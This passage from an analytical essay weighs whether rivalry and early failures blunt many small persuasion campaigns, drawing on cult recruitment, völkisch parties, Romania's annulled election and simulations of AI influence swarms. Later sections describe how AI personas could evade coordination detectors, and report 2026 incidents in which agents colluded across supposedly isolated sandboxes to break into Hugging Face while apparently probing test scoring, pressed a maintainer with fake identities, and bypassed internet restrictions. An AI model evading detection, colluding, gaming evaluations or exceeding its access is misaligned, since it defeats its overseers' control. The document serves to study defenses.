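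If this opposition kept recruitment low, the church should have found converts more easily before the opposition existed. The sociologist John Lofland spent time with the church's first American missionaries near San Francisco in the early 1960s, about a decade before the parents organized, and described them struggling to convert anyone. This suggests that recruitment was low because people weren't interested, although the missionaries' inexperience and obscurity weaken the comparison.

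*Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) followed people through a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71% left, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. This suggests that most people didn't join because the church had to compete with their friends, relatives and jobs.

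That kind of resistance keeps p low from the start. It isn't a societal immune response, because recruiters didn't trigger it, and nothing here suggests that it would strengthen if there were ten times as many recruiters.

The opposition probably had more effect on the groups' reputations and on people who had already joined. It also did harm when deprogrammers held adults against their will. A lawsuit by one of those adults, a member of a Pentecostal church, helped bankrupt the Cult Awareness Network in 1996. Barker had meanwhile founded INFORM, a British organization that the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Eileen Barker (b. 1938)* describes as offering evidence-based information about new religions. Worried parents could call it to find out whether a group was dangerous or just unusual.

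Some people tried several of these religions in turn, a path the sociologist James Richardson called a "conversion career". Someone who left one group could already be used to joining groups, which made them easier for the next group to recruit.

### What failed nationalists left to Hitler

The German word *völkisch* describes a nationalism based on ancestry, usually combined with hatred of Jews. After Germany's defeat in 1918, völkisch groups multiplied. The historian Ian Kershaw puts the number at around 70 by about 1920, with at least 15 in Munich. The German Workers' Party, which became the Nazi party, was one of the Munich groups and at first among the least impressive.

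The German Völkisch Protection and Defiance League was much larger, with well over 100,000 members at its height. Most German states banned it after right-wing extremists murdered Walther Rathenau, Germany's Jewish foreign minister, in June 1922. Uwe Lohalm, the league's historian, describes how many of its members and local organizers moved to the Nazis. The ban removed the leading group but drove many of its followers to a rival.

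The German Socialist Party, another völkisch group, won only about 7,000 votes in the national election of 1920. Some Nazi leaders wanted to merge with it. Hitler resigned from the Nazi party in July 1921 over merger plans and returned a few weeks later with almost complete control of it. From then on, rivals could join on his terms. In October 1922 Julius Streicher, who had already belonged to three other völkisch organizations, brought in his large following from Nuremberg, which by Kershaw's account roughly doubled the party's size. The party's newspaper had also come from another group, the Thule Society.

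The Nazis clearly gained from their rivals' failures. The union data are consistent with this. Van der Linden reports that unions formed by merger were the least likely to disband, followed by those that split from an existing union, while unions that started from scratch were the most likely to disband. Experienced organizers and existing members seem to give a new organization an advantage.

But these gains didn't bring Hitler close to power. In May 1924, an alliance of Nazis and other völkisch politicians won 6.5% of the vote. By 1928 the Nazis dominated the völkisch vote, but that vote had shrunk, and they won only 2.6%. After the Depression began, their share rose to 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932.

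Even if everyone who backed the alliance in May 1924 voted Nazi in July 1932, they would have cast only about one in seven of the party's votes. Using statistical analysis of the elections, Jürgen Falter traced the rest mainly to former supporters of conservative and liberal parties and to people who hadn't voted. The failed groups mostly contributed leaders and activists, who kept the party going until a crisis brought it voters.

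When Oswald Mosley founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932, he recruited many experienced activists from the older British Fascists. His party grew to perhaps 50,000 members but never won a seat in Parliament. Britain had a milder depression and an electoral system that disadvantages small parties, so recruiting a rival's activists evidently isn't enough to win seats.

Failed campaigns can make a later one easier to build. The formula for independent attempts omits this effect. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 1% of its current value. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 16%, compared with 10% if failures don't affect later attempts.

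### One office, one winner

Rival campaigns can share an audience, since the same person can follow three conspiracy channels and donate to two of them, but only one campaign can win the presidency. As in a Tullock contest, each additional challenger lowers the other challengers' odds of winning but raises the odds that one of the challengers wins.

Voting rules affect how easily a manipulator can benefit from divided opponents. In a two-round election, the top two candidates advance, so a candidate needs fewer votes to come second when the vote is split more ways. Five equally popular candidates would get 20% each, and fourteen would get about 7%. Honest candidates who refuse to step aside for one another can therefore make it easier for a manipulator to reach the second round.

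Rivals can also hand a movement the office they are competing for. The Nazis' share of the vote fell to 33% in November 1932, and they never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after conservative politicians with ambitions of their own persuaded him that they could control Hitler.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was in single digits in most polls shortly before Romania's presidential election of November 24, 2024. He declared no campaign spending, but came first with 22.9% of the vote after a surge of attention on TikTok. Elena Lasconi and Marcel Ciolacu each had about 19.2%, separated by only 2,740 votes. George Simion, another nationalist, had 13.9%.

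On December 4, the outgoing president released intelligence documents about the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and about $381,000 in payments from one businessman's account to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. They also described similarities to Russian operations elsewhere, but included no proof that Russia directed the campaign. Two days later, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

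The campaign had several sources. TikTok removed more than 27,000 accounts that it attributed to a seller of fake engagement. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but said that someone had changed it without its approval, which would mean that the party helped a rival by accident.

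In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, and the prosecutor general accused Russia of waging a hybrid campaign against Romania. An indictment does not establish guilt, and an alleged plot in December is little evidence of who organized the TikTok promotion in November. The public evidence that the campaign was coordinated and partly hidden is much stronger than the evidence for any single account of who directed it.

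It is also unclear whether the campaign decided the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place. If the people the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed home, it had to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the runoff. If they would otherwise have voted for Lasconi or Ciolacu, one in nine could have been enough. The votes needed were therefore between 2.5% and 3.8% of all votes cast, somewhat more than the usual effect of one or two percentage points in studies of propaganda. Inflation and anger at the governing parties could explain much of his support, but not why it went to him rather than to Simion.

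In March 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and he backed Simion. Simion won 41% in the first round on May 4, more than the 36.8% he and Georgescu had won together in November. Blocking one candidate had moved his followers to another, much as the German ban of 1922 did. But the nationalists still lost the runoff, because most voters preferred the mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, who beat Simion by 53.6% to 46.4%.

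In January 2025, tens of thousands of people protested in Bucharest against the annulment, and many believed that the establishment had canceled a vote it was about to lose. That month the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

Turnout was more reassuring. It was about 53% in the first round of both elections and rose to almost 65% in the 2025 runoff, so the annulment evidently didn't convince many people that voting was pointless. Some may have voted because they were angry about the annulment. Nobody can say how much trust Romania would have lost if the court had let the runoff go ahead and Georgescu had won.

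### The movements that left no records

This section includes the Nazis and the Moonies because they became famous. Thousands of other groups never attracted enough people to fill a small room, and most of them left nothing for historians to find.

Carroll's data on carmakers show how much it can matter which organizations a history includes. He and Hannan identified 2,149 American firms that produced cars between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 other organized attempts that never reached production. Counting only the producers would make the odds of lasting success look more than twice as good as they were. Excluding firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would drop the early years of Buick, Oldsmobile and Packard, because successful firms often look like failures at first.

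The studies of protest groups have similar gaps. Minkoff drew her sample from a national directory that she warns may underrepresent small, short-lived and radical groups. Olzak and Ryo used the same directory data and took their protest counts from the *New York Times*, which was more likely to report large, nearby or violent events. Because the directory data omit many groups that failed quickly, they probably make survival look easier than it was. They could also hide the effect of crowding, if groups founded in crowded years died before anyone listed them.

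The bias is odder for the völkisch groups. Historians have looked hard for Hitler's early rivals because Hitler won. In a country where no such group came to power, few people would have checked whether the capital had 15 of them or 50, so failed groups are best documented where another one succeeded. One winner among about 70 groups is a rate of 1.4%, but it can't be used to estimate p because the country was chosen for having a winner.

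Barker avoided much of this problem by starting with everyone who came to a workshop, including the 90% who went home. Historians could do something similar for political movements by choosing ten European countries without regard to what happened there later, listing every nationalist group active in 1920, and recording how many ever held national office and where members of the rest went.

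## Whether these defenses would hold against many AI-run campaigns

Rival movements quarrel, lose members and run out of money. An attacker who ran 5,000 campaigns with copies of one AI system might have fewer of these problems. But the copies could share weaknesses that 5,000 separate human groups wouldn't, so it isn't clear whether the defenses would work better or worse against the AI-run campaigns.

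### What a swarm is and how much of it exists

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt as people and platforms react, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat a message on a schedule, whereas a swarm could hold a different conversation with each person and try something else when one approach failed.

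In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine human staff with AI, as Dark Clark's did, to come first. People would supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgment, and AI would supply translation and volume.

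The main claims about swarms have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Propagandists can publish more with AI and stay credible | One state-backed campaign's output rose after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility |
| Propagandists publish material for AI systems to learn from | The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to do this |
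| AI agents coordinate without human direction | Simulations, and a cyberattack in July 2026 |
| One operator runs thousands of adaptive personas for months | Projection |
| A swarm runs millions of small tests to find the best wording | Projection |

### Why the campaigns might fail together

Defenders' best hope is that copies of one AI system behave alike. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for accounts that are too similar to be independent, and one simulation suggests that AI operators would be easy to find this way.

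Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were operators promoting a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed strategy and adopted the most popular suggestions.

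| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reshared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of operators' reshares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

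Coordination got the operators more reshares but also made their posts more alike. The posts were already very similar when the operators didn't know about one another, so a common goal and common instructions might be enough to expose a network. However, nobody had told these operators to avoid detection. AI also wrote the ordinary users' posts, but those were much less alike, so an attacker could probably reduce the similarity by giving each campaign its own personas and subject.

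Copies of a model may also refuse the same jobs. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) assigned AI campaigners to argue for and against eight claims before a population of 30 AI agents. All the campaigners ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Those assigned to argue that childhood MMR vaccination causes autism argued that it doesn't in 97% of their messages, and those assigned to argue that 5G networks harm people's health did so in 7% of theirs.

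If every attacker had used that model, most of a flood of campaigns for those claims would have failed before reaching anyone. But the campaigners argued their assigned side in 76% to 100% of messages on contested claims, such as the claim that remote work makes people less productive. Political campaigns are often about contested claims, and an attacker can also switch to a model that refuses less.

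Campaigns with different aims might also weaken each other's effects. Nasim and Fay ran each simulation with no campaign, with one, and with two opposing campaigns that had equal budgets. On the contested claims, each campaign moved average opinion toward its own position when it ran alone. When both ran, average opinion ended up between those two results or close to the no-campaign result.

Nasim and Fay's simulation went from one campaign to two opposed ones, which is far from 5,000 campaigns with assorted aims. It is also doubtful that the simulated population behaves like real people. Nasim and Fay cite research showing that AI agents in group discussions converge more than humans do. In their simulation, the campaigns' effects didn't fade during eight rounds without messages, whereas chatbots' effects on real people mostly fade within months.

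In 2025, many more campaigns competed for one simulated electorate in Capture the Narrative, a four-week contest for Australian students. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes the setting, a close presidential race in a fictional republic whose AI-controlled citizens use a social network. More than 75 teams built bots to influence the citizens. *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) reports that some teams flooded citizens with messages to drown out competitors, while others posted when their competitors were offline. Some teams cooperated and amplified each other's posts.

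The 75 teams swung the result by almost two percentage points. That could mean that rivalry canceled out most of their work, or that the simulated citizens were hard to persuade. To find out which, the organizers would have needed to repeat the election with different numbers of teams. Since the race had only two leading candidates, many of the teams must have wanted the same result.

Schroeder and colleagues concede that some things would help defenders. People are growing more skeptical of unverified posts, and some are moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Platforms also have a financial reason to act if AI-written posts start driving users away. But Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to look for the level of manipulation that keeps users engaged without making the platform unstable, rather than try to eliminate it.

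### How campaigns could stay small and stay apart

Many detectors look for accounts that act in unison. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI personas could evade these detectors by using different slang, realistic profile pictures and irregular posting times. Swarms of these personas might also act faster than defenders can respond. In a harassment campaign, for example, the victim may quit public life before a monitoring team can tell that the critics aren't real.

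A campaign can also avoid attention by staying small, which suits an attacker who needs only one well-placed recruit. To swing an election, small campaigns have to add up to something large. In Georgia in 2020, 5,000 campaigns for the same candidate could have supplied a margin as large as Biden's by gaining fewer than three votes each. No single campaign would look important, but together they would count as one attempt rather than 5,000 separate chances to succeed.

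Campaigns with one owner can divide up an audience instead of competing for it. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to map a social network, find its communities and write different messages for each. Some of Orlando and colleagues' operators suggested that each member emphasize a different part of the story, but they didn't reach a more varied audience. A score for how evenly their interactions were spread across users stayed at about 0.62 in all three versions of the experiment. Coordinated operators' posts did spread further, and users who opposed the campaign's politics adopted its hashtag fastest when the operators shared a strategy. The experiment had only 40 ordinary users, so there wasn't much of an audience to divide.

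In one case in *IO Factory*, a single set of operators promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and moved the simulated public by 0.130 and 0.132 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 10. The operators who worked only on lowering trust in public institutions moved it by 0.336 points. Divided effort could explain part of the difference, but so could the choice of subjects. The software gives less weight to each repeated view of the same post, so saturation is partly built in and the software can't be used to test for it.

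None of these simulations measures how p changes as campaigns multiply. Nasim and Fay come closest, with zero, one and two.

It is also uncertain whether copies of a misaligned AI would want the same thing. If they did, they could avoid rivalry, but in a large group, one copy might still report the others. If each of 1,200 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one did. This calculation uses the same formula as the attacker's and has the same flaw, because copies of one model probably don't make independent decisions. If one is willing to keep quiet, the rest may be too.

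### Barnes's scenarios and the replies

In late 2021, Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organization METR, wrote *Risks from AI persuasion*, which considers how societies would react to persuasive AI. She doubted that brief messages could change many minds, partly because evolution should have left strangers few easy ways to manipulate people. She worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months.

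Barnes imagined an AI that talks to someone who knows it may be lying and has a 50% chance of becoming that person's most trusted source for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that such an AI would be possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% each to an AI companion and an AI assistant that would influence people more slowly, and called all these numbers "very made-up".

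In her optimistic scenario, heavy-handed state propaganda provokes ridicule, and most people use filters that block content unless it comes from a verified human or a certified truthful AI. In her pessimistic scenario, much of the harm comes from fear of manipulation. People become so worried about disinformation reaching their children that they eagerly adopt technology to lock in their own beliefs.

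In her central scenario, the most relevant to a flood of small campaigns, some people use AI personas to start cults, and governments ban the practice. The authorities close any cult that gets too big, which feeds conspiracy theories, but small ones keep appearing and last for a while. By then 1% of people have given money to one of these cults or regularly chat with its AI. In a country of 50 million, that would be 500,000 people, even though society had noticed the problem and responded.

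One commenter replied that Barnes had neglected more ordinary dangers, such as AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective by 2026, without any charming chatbots. Ideologies with the best tools would then take followers from those without them. Rivalry protects people in this scenario only if the rivals have similar tools.

Another commenter suggested that an AI that produced most media and helped raise children could take control so gradually that nobody noticed. The public would have no early failures to learn from. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes the same problem on a smaller scale, where an official trusts an assistant that is usually accurate.

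Governments already depend on expert advisers who exaggerate the importance of their own fields. They mostly cope, partly because the advisers disagree with one another. If every ministry consulted copies of the same AI, a second opinion would be much less useful.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can also use AI. Barnes was most enthusiastic about tools that distinguish manipulative from informative content, so that people could filter what they see. Schroeder and colleagues similarly propose optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They also want researchers to release simulated swarms into artificial social networks to see what detectors miss.

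Their other proposals include:

- A network of universities and nonprofits, called an AI Influence Observatory, that would share evidence of manipulation
- Ways for people to prove they are human while still posting anonymously
- Small subscription fees for accounts
- Rules that stop platforms from sharing revenue with manipulative accounts or counting fake engagement

Schroeder and colleagues want to make each campaign more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect to stop every one. A fee of $1 a month, for example, would be trivial for most users but would cost someone with 100,000 fake accounts $1.2 million a year. That would reduce the number of attempts, n, even if p stayed the same. Attackers could still hijack real people's accounts, and some people can't pay or lack the documents to prove who they are.

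Schroeder and colleagues think friendly AI swarms would be at a disadvantage against hostile ones, because honest defenders can't impersonate people and outrage usually spreads better than careful correction. If defenders posted as much as attackers did, they would also help bury human conversation. Schroeder and colleagues would allow AI counter-messages only where someone has verified manipulation, with clear labels and independent oversight.

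Researchers have begun to simulate contests between AI-run campaigns. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (2025) presents a wargame in which red and blue AI agents broadcast competing messages to a population. Nasim and Fay describe a related simulation in which AI debunkers that used a lot of their resources early made quick gains but then had too few left to keep them.

In Nasim and Fay's simulation, the side promoting a claim did better when it spent its budget at a different time from its opponent. When the topic was whether economic growth can be separated from carbon emissions, that side gained 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 by campaigning early against a late opponent, but only 0.06 when both campaigned early. The opponent did better by campaigning early against an early campaign and late against a late one. The timing advantage was barely distinguishable from chance on this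 topic when they compared all the schedules, although a similar pattern appeared in tests with another topic and another network. If the pattern holds for people, defenders should save some of their budget until they know when the attack is coming.

Attackers can also target the AI tools that defenders rely on. The Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training AI models. A model trained on the false stories may repeat them to people who never visited the sites.

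The publishing is documented, but its effect on AI models is harder to establish. When a chatbot repeats one of these stories, it may be because little else has been written on the subject.

A widely used AI filter would also give defenders a shared weakness. If everyone relied on the same filter and it missed 2% of false stories, an attacker who tried 100 unrelated stories would have an 87% chance of getting at least one past everybody. Several filters built in different ways would be safer because they are less likely to all miss the same story, just as an attacker's unrelated methods are less likely to all fail at once.

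Barnes warned of a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the most persuasive AI systems could take over any effort to certify truthful AI. She concluded that people need to adopt trustworthy filters before powerfully persuasive systems arrive. A filter adopted later might be one that manipulators recommended.

Human fact-checkers are vulnerable too. Operation Overload sends them fake requests, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research from Ethiopia and Mali in which political pressure and a lack of reliable sources steered fact-checkers away from sensitive claims. Corrections may also miss people who hear an online rumor by radio or word of mouth. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. Low internet use also limits how many people a swarm can reach directly.

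### The incidents of July to September 2026

Several AI systems misbehaved in the summer of 2026, and the reactions provide some evidence about whether early failures lead to better defenses. Most of these incidents were intrusions into computer systems rather than persuasion campaigns, so they can show how AI agents cooperate and how institutions respond, but not how well people resist manipulation.

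In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

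This is the best real evidence that AI agents can team up without permission. But these agents were all taking the same test, so they had an obvious reason to help each other. Agents working for 5,000 campaigns with different aims would have less in common.

Another incident was closer to persuasion. An AI agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but he rejected it. Maintainers decide which changes go into freely shared software, and a careful one is a good defense against a single attempt. But if an agent approached 100 maintainers who each had a 5% chance of giving in, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one did.

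The responses were quick by the standards of platform enforcement. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, the company disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. But if an attacker started 100 campaigns a day over those nine days, each with a 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Other discoveries took much longer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches Anthropic disclosed on July 30 occurred in tests going back to April.

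OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These measures didn't prevent another failure on September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with any evaluation or use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a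 new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Government inquiries followed more slowly, and not all were reactions to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide investigation on September 30, but Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Compliance is voluntary, and the Associated Press described the accord as a way for the companies to "self-police".

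So early failures led to costly precautions within weeks, which supports the argument that a flood of clumsy attempts would put defenders on guard. The pauses affected many copies at once because each company controlled its own models, but neither could pause a model that an attacker had stolen or legally downloaded. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and had good reason to report it, whereas a voter persuaded by a chatbot usually doesn't know there is anything to report.
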